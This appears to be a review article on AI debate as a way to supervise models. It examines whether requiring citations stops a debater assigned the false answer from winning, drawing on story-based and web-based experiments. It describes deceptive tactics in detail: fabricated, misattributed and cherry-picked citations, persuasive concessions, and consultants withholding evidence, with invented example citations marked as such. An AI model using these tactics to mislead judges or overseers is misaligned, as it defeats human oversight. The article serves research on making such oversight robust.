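# Citation requirements and web sources in AI debate

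## Why debaters might be required to cite sources

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer alone. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than they do decides between them. The judge may be a person or another AI model. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) described debate as a training game in which the same system plays both sides and the side that convinces the judge earns the reward.

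Designers of such debates can add a citation requirement, a rule that debaters must cite a source for factual claims that the judge or a software tool can inspect. The rule seems sensible, and courts and scientific journals have versions of it, but it is less clear whether it makes the debater on the false side win less often.

### The debate game

In the simplest version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner. Since one debater's gain is the other's loss, each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

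The proposal rests on a claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. One of their examples, about counting primes, shows why it might. Suppose a debater, Alice, states how many prime numbers there are below a million. The judge cannot count them, but Alice must also say how many are in each half of the range, and the judge can check that the two counts add up to her total. If the total is false, at least one of the two counts is false too. Her opponent, Bob, only has to identify a false count, while Alice has to defend it by splitting that half again and telling a new lie. After about twenty rounds, the dispute has narrowed to a single number, which the judge can test.

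That dispute ends because the judge can check its last step. Without such a step, two debaters could argue forever. Many questions concern material too large to show a judge, such as the whole internet, so Irving and colleagues let the debaters reveal small parts of it, like a piece of a webpage. They add that debate works only if the revealed part "cannot be a lie".

### Consultancy and the deceptive win rate

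In the 2018 proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may agree. Researchers who test debate often assign the answers instead. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave one debater the correct answer to a two-option question and the other the incorrect answer, to see whether the judge would choose correctly. The debater with the correct answer is called the honest debater and the other the dishonest debater, based only on the side each has to argue.

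Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI argues to the judge for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's length limits so that the judge would get as much argument per round as in a debate. They meant consultancy as a worst-case stand-in for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training a model on people's ratings of its outputs. If the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the training teaches the model to sound truthful whether or not it is.

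*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) argues that comparing debate with consultancy can make consultancy look worse than it is if the consultant is forced to defend an answer it would not endorse. The paper favors a version in which the consultant picks its own answer. This objection matters more for whether debate beats a single adviser than for the citation requirement, where the natural comparison is between the same debate with and without the rule.

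To make that comparison one needs a number. The deceptive win rate is the share of sessions with an advocate for the false answer in which the judge ends up choosing that answer. In a debate with one true and one false side, every session has such an advocate, and a judge who errs has by definition chosen the dishonest debater's answer. Writing *D* for the deceptive win rate and *A* for the judge's accuracy:

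*D* = 1 − *A*

If a judge who must choose a side is right in 80 debates out of 100, the dishonest debater has won the other 20. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) describes a version of debate in which a judge who has not seen a satisfactory case may stay at 50-50. To count the dishonest debater's wins there, we have to subtract the undecided debates as well as the ones the judge got right.

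In consultancy, overall accuracy doesn't determine the deception rate *D*, because only half the sessions have an advocate for the false answer. If *T* is the judge's accuracy when the consultant argues for the truth, overall accuracy is the average of *T* and 1 − *D*. An accuracy of 75% could therefore mean that the consultant never deceives the judge (*T* = 50%, *D* = 0) or that it does so in half the sessions where it argues for the false answer (*T* = 100%, *D* = 50%). Comparing deception in debate and consultancy requires separate consultancy results for true and false answers.

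### What a citation adds

The COVID-19 claims listed for debate in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) come from *Check-COVID* (Wang, Harwood and colleagues, 2023), a set of news claims labelled by experts. One of them is that homemade cloth masks block aerosols (fine airborne particles) less well than surgical masks.

The claim is probably true, but it depends on fit. Zeilinger, Brunevskaya and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of cloth face masks to prevent viral spread*, pooled twelve studies and found that surgical masks outperformed single-layer cotton ones by 1.25 standard deviations on average. The 95% interval (−0.47 to 2.97) included no difference, and the advantage disappeared when the surgical mask left a gap at the face. The honest debater, who defends the claim here, would do well to say "properly fitted" early on.

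Suppose two debaters argue, without citing sources, about whether a sewn mask works as well as a surgical mask. The dishonest debater says that a mask sewn for one person's face leaves no gaps, that a surgical mask gapes at the cheeks, and that hospital tests have confirmed the two perform alike. The honest debater replies that surgical fabric is a much better filter and that there were no such tests. A judge who cannot look anything up can only compare how coherent the two accounts are, and the dishonest one is fairly coherent. *AI safety via debate* raises the worry that people judge arguments by what they already believe, and a judge who sewed masks in 2020 may already be inclined to believe the dishonest debater. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) makes the general point that a compelling lie may defeat the correct answer on questions such as which of two immigration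 policies is better.

The lie about the hospital tests took no effort to tell, and the honest debater could deny it but not show that it was false. This made the lie harder to refute than to tell, whereas debate depends on lies being easier to refute.

A citation requirement is meant to reverse this. The dishonest debater now has to say which hospital tests, and where they were published, so that the judge, a tool or the opponent can open the source. Bowman says debaters should back contingent factual claims with evidence, such as a link to a scientific paper or code that the judge can run, and gives this as the reason why debate between systems trained to win does not simply turn into deception.

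Requiring citations also makes the judge's job easier. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a language model to answer questions by browsing the web and quoting what it found, and they required references partly to help the people rating the answers. Deciding whether a given set of sources supports a claim is much easier than deciding whether an arbitrary claim is true, and it is also easier to write a procedure for it that different raters will apply in the same way.

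Citing sources helps only if someone can open them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) shows the sensible policy when nobody can. Its judge checks solutions to mathematics problems without search or any other tool, and is warned that a debater may cite non-existent results as facts. A solution that relies on an advanced outside result without proving it counts as wrong. This rule works in mathematics because a debater can write out the proof, but reasoning can't replace a measurement, such as how many particles get through a mask.

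Citations could also help the dishonest debater if nobody opens them. Nakano and colleagues warn that citations make a model's answers look more authoritative, and that people who already rely too heavily on automated systems may trust those answers too much as a result.

### A fixed text and the open web

How much a citation requirement has to accomplish depends on where the sources come from. In many experiments, they come from one fixed text. Michael and colleagues used short stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) used detective stories, gave both debaters access to the same pool of evidence, and barred them from bringing in anything else.

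When a debate is about a fixed text, such as a story, the experimenters supply the source, so it certainly exists. It is also reliable, because the text determines what happens in the story. Software can compare each quotation with the text word for word and mark the matches as verified quotes, as in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, where the judge was told to trust only those. The length of the text also limits selective quotation. Bowman notes that if such a debate runs long enough, the debaters end up quoting the entire story, and the judge can read it and ignore them.

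An open-domain debate, whose evidence may come from anywhere but is usually from the web, has none of these protections. A debater can make up a source, or find a real one that is wrong. There are always more sources, so the judge can never read them all. Yet debate would have to work in this setting to be of much use. In their plans for future research, Michael and colleagues expected that debates about computer programs would need tools for running code, and that open-ended questions "will require links to web resources".

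### The argument in premises

Set out in full, the case for a citation requirement in open-domain debate runs as follows.

1. The sources that debaters cite exist.
2. Each source supports the claim to which the debater attaches it.
3. The sources are reliable.
4. Taken together, the sources that reach the judge fairly represent the available evidence.
5. The judge, a tool or the opponent catches breaches of premises 1 to 4, and the judge punishes them, often enough that a breach does not pay.
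6. Therefore the dishonest debater wins less often than in the same debate without the requirement.

The argument depends most on premise 5, because a dishonest debater has a strong incentive to break the others. Premise 5 depends largely on the checking rate, the share of citations that a judge or tool opens and compares with the claim. A rule against inventing sources does little if that share is close to zero.

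The conclusion also holds only if a fair sample of the evidence favours the true answer and the judge can follow that evidence. Neither condition depends on citation practice. In the case of masks, the first seems to hold, and the second requires the judge to understand why fit matters.

A citation requirement also binds honest debaters, and some true claims are hard to cite. Bowman describes a set of very difficult science questions that draw on specialists' tradecraft. The answer to one depends partly on a compound being bright yellow, and many papers that discuss such a compound may never mention its colour. An honest debater who knows the colour but cannot find a page to cite for it is worse off under the requirement.

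The mask claim illustrates how each of the first four premises can fail. Suppose the dishonest debater wants to show that homemade cloth masks work as well as surgical ones. The four citations below are invented examples, though the second and fourth misuse real papers.

The first citation is to "Harlow and Pettit (2021), Aerosol capture by home-sewn masks, *Journal of Respiratory Textiles*". The authors, the article and the journal are all made up, so this is a fabricated citation and premise 1 does not hold. Anyone who searched for the title would discover this in seconds.

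For the second, the debater writes that Zeilinger and colleagues found that cloth masks filter as well as properly fitted surgical masks. The paper is real and the link opens, but it concludes the opposite. This is a misattributed citation, which breaks premise 2. A tool that only tests whether sources exist would miss this, so somebody has to read at least the abstract.

The third is to the website of "Maple Lane Masks", an imaginary shop that claims on a product page that its cotton masks stop as many aerosols as any surgical mask. In the example, the page exists and the debater quotes it correctly, so software that compares quotations with their sources would mark this one as verified. But premise 3 fails, because the shop has published no measurements and wants to sell masks.

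The fourth is the hardest to deal with. The debater quotes the conclusion of *Measuring the fitted filtration efficiency of cloth masks, medical masks and respirators* (Tomkins, Dulai and colleagues, 2025) that cotton masks with two layers and a good fit "filter in the same range as level 1 masks". The quotation is exact, and the study rightly measured masks on people's faces. But level 1 is the lower of the two grades of certified medical mask that the researchers tested. Cloth filtered 47–55% of particles and level 1 masks 52–60%, but the debater omits that level 3 masks filtered 60–77%. If the judge wants more evidence, the debater can turn to a review, *Efficacy and Use of Cloth Masks*, and report one experiment in which homemade masks blocked 95.15% of a virus against 97.14% for surgical masks, while omitting the three studies in the same review in which cloth did worse.

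This is cherry-picking, and it breaks premise 4 even though every citation passes a check. A judge who opens the link can catch it only by reading past the quoted line, and even then will miss contrary evidence in other papers. The honest debater is better placed to catch it and can answer with the level 3 figure from the same abstract. Nakano and colleagues noted a related problem in their own training, which rewarded references that raters would find convincing, whether or not those references gave a fair picture. They proposed debate as one remedy.

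## Debates over a fixed text with machine-checked quotations

In many of the best-known experiments on AI debate, the judge answers a question about a short story that only the debaters have read. The judge relies on what the debaters say about the story and the passages they quote. The questions come from QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Researchers usually keep two of each question's four answers, the correct one and a tempting wrong one.

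A fixed text and machine-checked quotations are easy conditions for a citation requirement. If the requirement did not hinder the dishonest debater here, there would be little reason to expect it to do so on the open web.

### How the quotation tool works

Ansh Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a procedure for checking quotations. An AI debater puts tags around each passage it quotes from the story, and a program searches the story for those words. The program labels the passage as verified if it finds them and unverified if it doesn't. The judge reads the argument with these labels and is told to trust only the verified quotes. The program doesn't check text in ordinary quotation marks, and the judge is supposed to distrust that too.

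Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used nearly the same tool in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their program ignores capitalization and punctuation but otherwise requires an exact match. Both programs give the same label to an honest debater who miscopies one word and a dishonest one who makes up a sentence. Khan and colleagues also told their debaters to point out when an opponent had quoted nothing.

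In the study by Michael and colleagues, human debaters used a web platform with a similar function. The judge saw certified quotations highlighted in yellow, next to a panel that listed them in the order they occur in the story. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) uses the same labels in debates about whether an AI model's response contains errors. The debaters there quote from the requirements of the task rather than a story.

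### What a matching quotation leaves open

A fixed text by itself satisfies premises 1 and 3, the existence and reliability of the source. The tool satisfies part of premise 5. It checks whether the words of every quotation a debater tags are in the story, so the checking rate on that narrow question is 100%, but the judge still has to act on the label.

A matched quotation only partly secures premise 2, that the source supports the claim. The match proves that the words are in the story, but they may not mean what the debater says they mean. In one transcript from Radhakrishnan's update, for example, the debaters argue over whether a character named Dan took another, named Blote, to a time machine factory or to a prison. The debater for the factory quoted Blote as he arrives and admires what he takes to be an assembly area, where the machines have "a bar-type construction". The program verified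 this quotation, which reads very much like a joke about prison bars. The debater for the prison relied on a passage in which the two pass through a barred door, and the program labelled that passage unverified.

The correct answer is the prison, but to choose it a judge has to side with the debater whose main quotation has the label that means "do not trust". A judge who followed the instructions exactly might well pick the factory.

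Premise 4 is wide open. A program that looks up the passages a debater quoted cannot reveal the ones the debater left out.

### Results with human debaters

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people as debaters and judges, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team. They used science fiction stories so that judges could almost never guess the answer from general knowledge. Each debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including at most 250 characters of quotation. Judges could question the debaters and decided when to stop, but each extra round slightly lowered their score.

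Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies. The ten-point difference understates how much an opposing debater helped, because the consultant was honest in half of the consultancies. Dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time, compared with 16% for dishonest debaters.

Judges also needed surprisingly little of the text. The average story was about 27,700 characters long, and the average debate revealed 3.5% of it, or just under 1,000 characters. This is encouraging for debates about bodies of evidence that no judge could read in full, though a short story is very different from the internet.

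The same team tried GPT-4 as the debater and found no advantage for debate, with 78% accuracy against 80% in consultancy. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text per round as the human debaters, and about a third of what it quoted in debates was repetition. It was also bad at deceiving judges. As a consultant defending the false answer, it deceived the judge only 13% of the time, while as a dishonest debater it won 22% of its debates, so by this measure consultancy was safer than debate. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training to be helpful and honest may partly explain why it lied so badly. If so, the result would be weak evidence about a model that was good at deception.

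### Results with AI debaters

Khan and colleagues got better results from AI debaters by selecting their most persuasive arguments. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote sixteen versions of its argument, and a second model that had not seen the story picked the one most likely to convince a judge. Debates lasted three rounds, with arguments limited to 150 words, while consultants could write twice as much. Human judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. AI judges were right in 76% and 54%, respectively. Without arguments, human judges were right 60% of the time and AI judges 48%.

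| Study | Debaters | Judges | Accuracy in consultancy | Accuracy in debate | Dishonest debater wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 74% | 84% | 16% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 80% | 78% | 22% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 78% | 88% | 12% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | AI model | 54% | 76% | 24% |

The last column is one minus the accuracy in debate. The rows differ in their questions and procedures, so only figures in the same row can be compared fairly.

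Radhakrishnan trained the debater, a version of Claude 2, by rewarding it for arguments that won. Each debater wrote a single argument without seeing the other's. The judge was trained on the correct answers at the same time, and its accuracy on questions held out from training rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw only the question and the two answers got about 67%. Radhakrishnan set no limit on how much of the story a debater could quote, but was ready to impose one if the debaters began to paste in the whole passage. The amount they quoted stayed roughly constant throughout training.

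### Where judges went wrong

Michael et al. and Khan et al. both searched the sessions in which human judges had chosen the wrong answer for the causes of the error. A single error could have several causes.

In consultancy, the most common problem was that the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. This happened in 52% of the wrong verdicts in the first study and 74% in the second. Khan and colleagues describe consultants who quoted passages that seemed to support the false answer and avoided those that would have disproved it. When the judge asked for contrary evidence, these consultants gave none. An honest consultant would have had none to give either, so the judge learned little from asking. The judge would be deceived even if every quotation in such a session was accurate and verified, because premise 4 had failed.

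An opponent who has read the same story can supply the missing passage. Debates often went wrong because the honest debater failed to do so. Poor use of evidence by the honest side contributed to 46% of the wrong verdicts in debates in the first study and 67% in the second. Khan and colleagues found that the honest debater often failed to quote a line that would have settled the matter, or wasted space repeating an earlier quotation. Both teams find this encouraging because a more skilled debater should make fewer such mistakes. But a more skilled dishonest debater would also be harder to beat, as Michael and colleagues acknowledge. Michael and colleagues' percentages also rest on only about two dozen wrong verdicts in each format.

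Relying on quotations can make a correct answer hard to demonstrate. Khan and colleagues list this problem in 26% of the wrongly decided debates. A character's motive may be clear to anyone who reads the whole story, even if no single sentence states it. The honest debater then has to infer it from scattered hints, while the dishonest one may have a sentence to quote that seems to support the opposite. Bowman's chemist, who knows that a compound is yellow but can't find a page to cite for it, has much the same problem.

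Neither list includes a judge who believed an invented quotation, so the labels seem to have worked with human judges. AI judges were less reliable. Khan and colleagues report that theirs sometimes believed quotes labelled unverified, despite being instructed not to trust them, and that they revised their prompts to reduce the problem. Checking every quotation is less useful if the judge ignores the result, which is the second half of premise 5.

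Invented quotations may also be becoming less common. In a tournament between models, Khan and colleagues found that stronger debaters used more verified quotes, while weaker ones more often used passages that bore no resemblance to the text. If later models continued the pattern, the program would catch fewer and fewer invented quotations, and a dishonest debater's best remaining options would be to quote selectively and misinterpret the passages.

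### Whether the checking caused the gain

The comparison between debate and consultancy cannot show that machine-checked quotations protect judges from deception, because the consultants had the quotation tool as well. The difference was that judges heard from two advocates in debate and only one in consultancy.

The consultancy results suggest that verified quotations achieve little without an opponent. Michael and colleagues found that human consultants quoted more new text per round than the two debaters together, 402 characters against 362, and revealed 5.8% of the story over a whole session. Judges in consultancy therefore saw more verified text than judges in debate, but they were deceived more often. The researchers suggest that consultants have to rely on quotation because nobody vouches for their claims, whereas in debate a claim gains credibility when an informed opponent fails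 to refute it.

In Khan and colleagues' study, AI judges were right in 54% of consultancies. Half of the consultants argued for the correct answer and half for the incorrect one, so the judges believed honest consultants only about eight percentage points more often than dishonest ones. Seeing which quotations were genuine hardly helped them tell the two apart. AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did.

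Michael and colleagues discuss two earlier experiments by Parrish and colleagues (2022), also on QuALITY, in which debaters gave the judge arguments and snippets of the text, but debate did not significantly improve accuracy. The debates lasted only one or two turns, and the judges had 90 seconds with the full text, so perhaps they learned more from skimming it than from the debaters.

To find out what the tool contributes, someone has to run the same debate with and without it. Khan and colleagues did something close to this in an appendix. They kept the questions, used GPT-4-Turbo both as the debater and as the judge, and compared three rules:

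- debaters may only quote from the story
- debaters may only argue in their own words
- debaters may do both, as in the main experiment

The judge was least accurate when debaters could only argue, and most accurate when they could only quote. This means the dishonest side won debates most often when it could only argue. The order of accuracy was the same in consultancy. Khan and colleagues explain this by saying that an advocate for the false answer can lie more easily without quotations. These results are the most direct evidence from the fixed-text experiments that a citation requirement works as its supporters hope.

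Taking away the tool also took away the quotations, and Khan and colleagues did not try a version in which debaters could quote but no program checked them. The result therefore cannot separate the value of checking from the value of seeing parts of the story. Checking probably matters a good deal, since a debater who can invent quotations without being caught can also invent the plot, but the experiment did not test this. The judge was an AI model, and people may respond differently, although 81% of the human judges who answered a questionnaire in the same project said they relied mostly on quotes.

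The judge did worse when debaters could add their own words than when it saw quotations alone, so at least some of the dishonest side's advantage came from the prose explaining the quotations. Radhakrishnan noticed one way this can happen. Before the judge was trained alongside the debater, the debater learned to open its case for the false answer by conceding that the true one looked right at first glance. The judge responded well to this concession, which a check on quotations would not catch. Few questions outside a reading test can be argued by quotation alone, so a realistic citation requirement will have to allow prose.

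Khan and colleagues confine their results to settings where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Without it, they write, a debater with the false answer could make up another version of the story, and a judge who has not read the story would have no way to find out. They treat verified evidence as necessary for their result, which does not imply that it is sufficient. The quotation checker and the opponent probably depend on each other, because the opponent knows which passage is missing and the checker gives the judge a reason to believe the opponent who produces it.

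### Tasks without a text to quote

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on questions with and without a text to quote. Debate should do badly on questions without one if it depends on quotable text. In three of the nine tasks, the debaters could read and quote an article that the judge could not see, and a tool verified the quotations. Five other tasks, including mathematics, logic and general knowledge, had no article, and the last combined text with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four AI models of varying strength judged.

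Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, so debaters can do better than a single adviser even without a text to quote. The researchers point out, however, that consultancy is probably a weak standard, because the consultant is wrong half the time by design. A harder test is whether judges do better after a debate than when answering alone. On tasks with a hidden article, all the judges except the weakest did. On tasks without one, GPT-3.5 improved, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant change, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, got worse.

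The hidden text could explain that pattern just as well as the quotations, and more simply. A judge who has not seen the article must learn almost everything from the debaters, while a judge with the same information as the debaters can rely on its own knowledge and may do better that way. The tasks with a quotation tool are also the tasks with a hidden text, so the study cannot separate their effects. The researchers used GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, both with and without an explanatory article, but that comparison does not isolate the tool either, because the article gives the debaters an explanation of the answer as well as something to quote.

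When Kenton and colleagues gave the judge the article itself, every judge model did better than it had with any form of debate. A judge should therefore probably read the source directly when it is short enough.

All of these experiments used models that are now old. The most recent comparison of human and AI judges, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate scientific and technological developments. One question, which a citation could settle quickly, was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them and then gave up. The debaters' instructions asked for logical reasoning and persuasive rhetoric in at most 100 words per turn, but did not ask for citations. The debaters also had no source text or quotation tool.

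Human judges improved from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy made little difference. Results were mixed for AI judges that began without an assigned belief. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (not statistically significant), and the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and that these AI judges probably knew most of the facts already. Much the same explanation fits the earlier results.

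Human judges in Carro and colleagues' study still sided with the dishonest debater about 42% of the time, compared with 12% in Khan and colleagues' debates over stories. Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of their judges to start with a false belief about the topic, and each judge saw only one debate. Khan and colleagues selected and trained their judges and gave them stories they had no opinion about. Given these differences, the gap in error rates should not be attributed to the quotation tool.

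Debate's advantage over a single adviser has therefore held up for human judges, with newer debaters and without quotations. The fall in accuracy among some AI judges does not contradict the gains Khan and colleagues found, because Khan's judges could not see the story, whereas nothing was similarly hidden from the AI judges here. Neither result tests whether checked quotations still help when the debaters are as capable as today's. The best evidence on that question is still the three-way comparison with GPT-4-Turbo, in debates where the only source was a story both sides could read.

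## Debates that draw on the open web

In a debate that draws on the open web, someone has to find the evidence first, whereas in a debate about a story, the experimenters give both sides the text. The experimenters, the debaters or a separate AI model can do the searching, and the choice affects how much opportunity the dishonest debater has to mislead.

### How a web-grounded debate runs

Take the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks, with one debater for it and one against.

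The wording of a search query affects which sources a debate draws on. "Filtration of cloth and surgical masks" is likely to return laboratory tests, whereas "cloth masks work as well as surgical masks" is likely to return pages that agree with that claim. A dishonest debater that writes its own queries will prefer the second kind. Rahman and colleagues, in their study of COVID-19 claims, did all the searching themselves before the debates began. In *Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026), the debaters write their own queries and can write a new one each round after reading the other's last answer. For a claim about the baseball player Mel Ott, the early queries returned only season-by-season figures, but a later one for "total career RBIs" (runs batted in) returned the number needed to settle the claim.

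The search engine returns a ranked list of pages, and none of the parties to the debate controls the ranking. Debate systems also differ in how many results they use. Rahman and colleagues took the top 15 Google results for each claim, while Tool-MAD retrieves three documents for each query.

A debate that draws on the open web benefits from storing a dated copy of each page, because pages change. In Tool-MAD, one debater reads from a stored index of Wikipedia articles and the other searches the live web. In one case, the live search found that the Fort Myers police chief had recently died, which made a claim about the police department false, although the dataset's older label still counted it as true. Two honest debaters can therefore cite pages accurately and still contradict each other, so the judge needs to know the date of each page.

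The next step is to cut the pages down to passages. In *Exploring Health Misinformation Detection with Multi-Agent Debate* (Chen, Tsai and Peng, 2025), an AI model goes through each article and extracts the parts that support or refute the claim. This selection determines what the debaters can quote. If a passage misrepresents the page, a debater that copies it faithfully will too.

Next, the debaters write their arguments and attach citations. In Rahman and colleagues' study, the debaters marked the evidence they relied on and gave its web address. Tool-MAD's debaters only have to explain their answer using the documents they found.

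The opponent's reply then depends on what it can read. Chen and colleagues gave each side only the articles that support its position. A debater in their system can attack the other's argument but can't look up the article behind it, so it would have trouble exposing a misattributed citation.

Finally, the judge receives the record of the debate. In Tool-MAD, this includes the documents that the debaters retrieved, while Rahman and colleagues' judges saw only the arguments. In *MAD-Fact* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2025), three AI jurors search, argue among themselves and vote, and the judge only counts the votes.

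| Study | Who writes the queries | Who picks the passages | What the judge receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Experimenters | Experimenters, then debaters | Arguments with citations |
| Chen and colleagues | An AI model, before the debate | An AI model, for each side separately | Arguments |
| Jeong and colleagues | Each debater, in every round | Each debater | Arguments and retrieved documents |
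| Ning and colleagues | Any juror that decides to search | Jurors, from a shared pool | The jurors' votes and reasons |

### COVID-19 claims with sources the judge could not open

Rahman and colleagues' experiment is the most directly relevant to citations in open-domain debate, because it had human judges, opposing debaters and evidence from the web. They used 121 claims about COVID-19 and recruited 68 judges. Half held mainstream views about the disease, and the other half were skeptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work.

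GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultants. Each session had three rounds, in which the judge could ask questions. The judge gave a verdict of true or false before and after each session. After discarding poor-quality sessions, Rahman and colleagues had 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

The experimenters wanted both sides to have something to cite, so for each claim they built a pool of factual pages supporting the true version and misinformation supporting the false one. They found the factual pages easily, but often had to search unreliable sites on purpose or go through lower-ranked results to find the misinformation. This suggests that an ordinary search on these claims favors the truth, which the case for a citation requirement depends on. The judges, however, saw citations from both debaters and couldn't see how hard the experimenters had looked for them.

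The search results came with short excerpts, which GPT-4o expanded to give the debaters enough material to cite. Rahman and colleagues say they took care that the longer versions reflected the original pages, but GPT-4o could still have written a passage that a debater quoted word for word.

The debaters' prompt threatened deductions for misrepresented evidence, but it also described winning as "the primary objective, not absolute honesty". The threat was fairly weak because the judges had no access to the sources, so only the opponent could catch a bad citation. Rahman and colleagues deliberately withheld the sources from the judges to resemble the situation of people who have to assess an AI system's arguments without them.

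Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in consultancy. Most of the difference came from mainstream judges, who improved from 64.2% to 71.1% in debate but fell from 63.4% to 56.0% in consultancy. Skeptics improved under both procedures, and their final scores in debate and consultancy differed by about five points, which was not statistically significant.

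### How often the false side won

Rahman and colleagues don't give a deceptive win rate for consultancy, but the accuracies they report are enough to calculate one.

In 230 of the consultancies, the consultant argued for the false answer. The judge already believed that answer in 90 of them, and 18.9% of these judges ended up right, which leaves 73 wrong. In the other 140 the judge began with the correct answer, and 49.3% kept it, which leaves 71 wrong. The deceptive win rate is therefore

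*D* = (73 + 71) / 230 ≈ 63%

In debate, it is 30%. The same calculation works for each group of judges:

| Judges | Deceptive win rate in consultancy (calculated) | Deceptive win rate in debate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63% | 30% |
| Mainstream | 71% | 29% |
| Skeptical | 53% | 31% |

Some of the false side's wins took no persuasion, since many judges arrived with the wrong answer. With a false-side consultant, the share of judges who were wrong rose from 39% to 63%, while in debate it fell from 37% to 30%. Among judges who began with the right answer, false-side consultants talked 51% out of it, but only 12% to 20% switched to the wrong answer in debates, depending on how confident they had been at the start.

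As in the experiments with stories, the citations can't explain this difference, because the consultants had the same kind of pool and cited it in the same way. The 33-point gap measures the effect of adding an opponent when both sides cite sources. The consultancies show that a very high rate of deception is possible despite a citation requirement if nobody opens the sources or argues back. Because no consultant argued without citations, it's unknown whether the citations made the deception better or worse.

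The opponent seems to have mainly added more evidence. Two AI models rated the transcripts for persuasive strategies, and both detected the use of conflicting evidence for 67% of claims in debate. In consultancy, the figure was between 43% and 56%, depending on the judge's views and the consultant's side.

The consultancies came first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges had also practiced on several consultancies. They don't seem to have known much more about COVID-19, as their accuracy before the debates was only about two points higher, but they may well have been better at questioning the debaters and weighing the answers. The choice of judges probably accounts for some of the 33 points, though it is hard to believe that it accounts for most of them.

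Rahman and colleagues repeated the comparison with AI judges. GPT-4o was right in 69.8% of debates, about as often as people. It was right in 78.5% when its prompt described one of the human participants for it to imitate and the debaters knew the description. The imitation may not explain all of the gain, because the prompt also added a rule that the judge should treat evidence as verified if a highlighted point and a web address were both present. A made-up address would have met this rule, whereas in Khan and colleagues' debates a program marked evidence as verified only after finding the quoted words in the story.

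### Fact-checking systems that search

Designers of automated fact-checkers have also built debates that use the web, and some have measured what happens without retrieval. Their experiments test grounding, which means basing an argument on retrieved documents instead of the model's memory.

Jeong and colleagues tested Tool-MAD on 200 claims from each of four collections. FEVER and FEVEROUS contain claims derived from Wikipedia, while those in FAVIQ and AVeriTeC come from real-world settings. The system could answer that the documents supported the claim, refuted it or didn't settle it. The two debaters, both GPT-4o-mini, had up to three rounds, and a third model decided if they failed to agree. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when neither debater had a retrieval tool, when only one did, and when one had Wikipedia and the other had web search.

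| Claims | No retrieval | One debater with web search | One debater with Wikipedia | Wikipedia and web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 62.0 | 60.5 | 65.5 | 73.0 |
| FEVEROUS | 40.0 | 43.0 | 57.5 | 71.5 |
| FAVIQ | 60.0 | 63.5 | 63.5 | 77.5 |
| AVeriTeC | 45.0 | 53.5 | 58.0 | 62.0 |

With both tools, the system scored 11 to 31.5 points higher than it did when debating from memory. Two debaters with the same tool did worse than two with different tools, probably because debaters sharing a tool found mostly the same pages. Letting debaters rewrite their queries added at most 2.5 points.

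Retrieval did not help GPT-4o-mini when it worked alone. It averaged 47.0% across the four collections without tools and 44.0% as a single agent that could retrieve documents. Jeong and colleagues attribute the drop to irrelevant or incomplete documents. In a debate, the other side may have found better ones.

MAD-Fact checks long answers written by AI models. One model splits the answer into separate factual claims, and three jurors, with roles such as critic, scientist and news author, consider each claim in turn. The jurors share what they find in a pool that all of them can read. Ning and colleagues tested the system on two sets of claims with the search tool turned off. Performance on true claims fell only slightly. On false claims, the F1 score fell from 0.73 to 0.57 on one set and from 0.67 to 0.48 on the other. This score combines the share of false claims the system catches with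 how often it is right when it calls a claim false.

With search, the jurors caught about 32 of the 42 false claims in the first set, compared with about 22 without it. In the second set, they caught 42 of 56 with search and about 27 without it. Cutting the debate to a single round lowered the two F1 scores to 0.64 and 0.61, a smaller drop than removing search caused.

Chen and colleagues' system for health claims always retrieves, so it cannot show what retrieval adds. Their comparison was between the system with and without its debate. It begins by collecting ten articles and computing an agreement score:

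σ = Σ *r w v* / Σ *r w*

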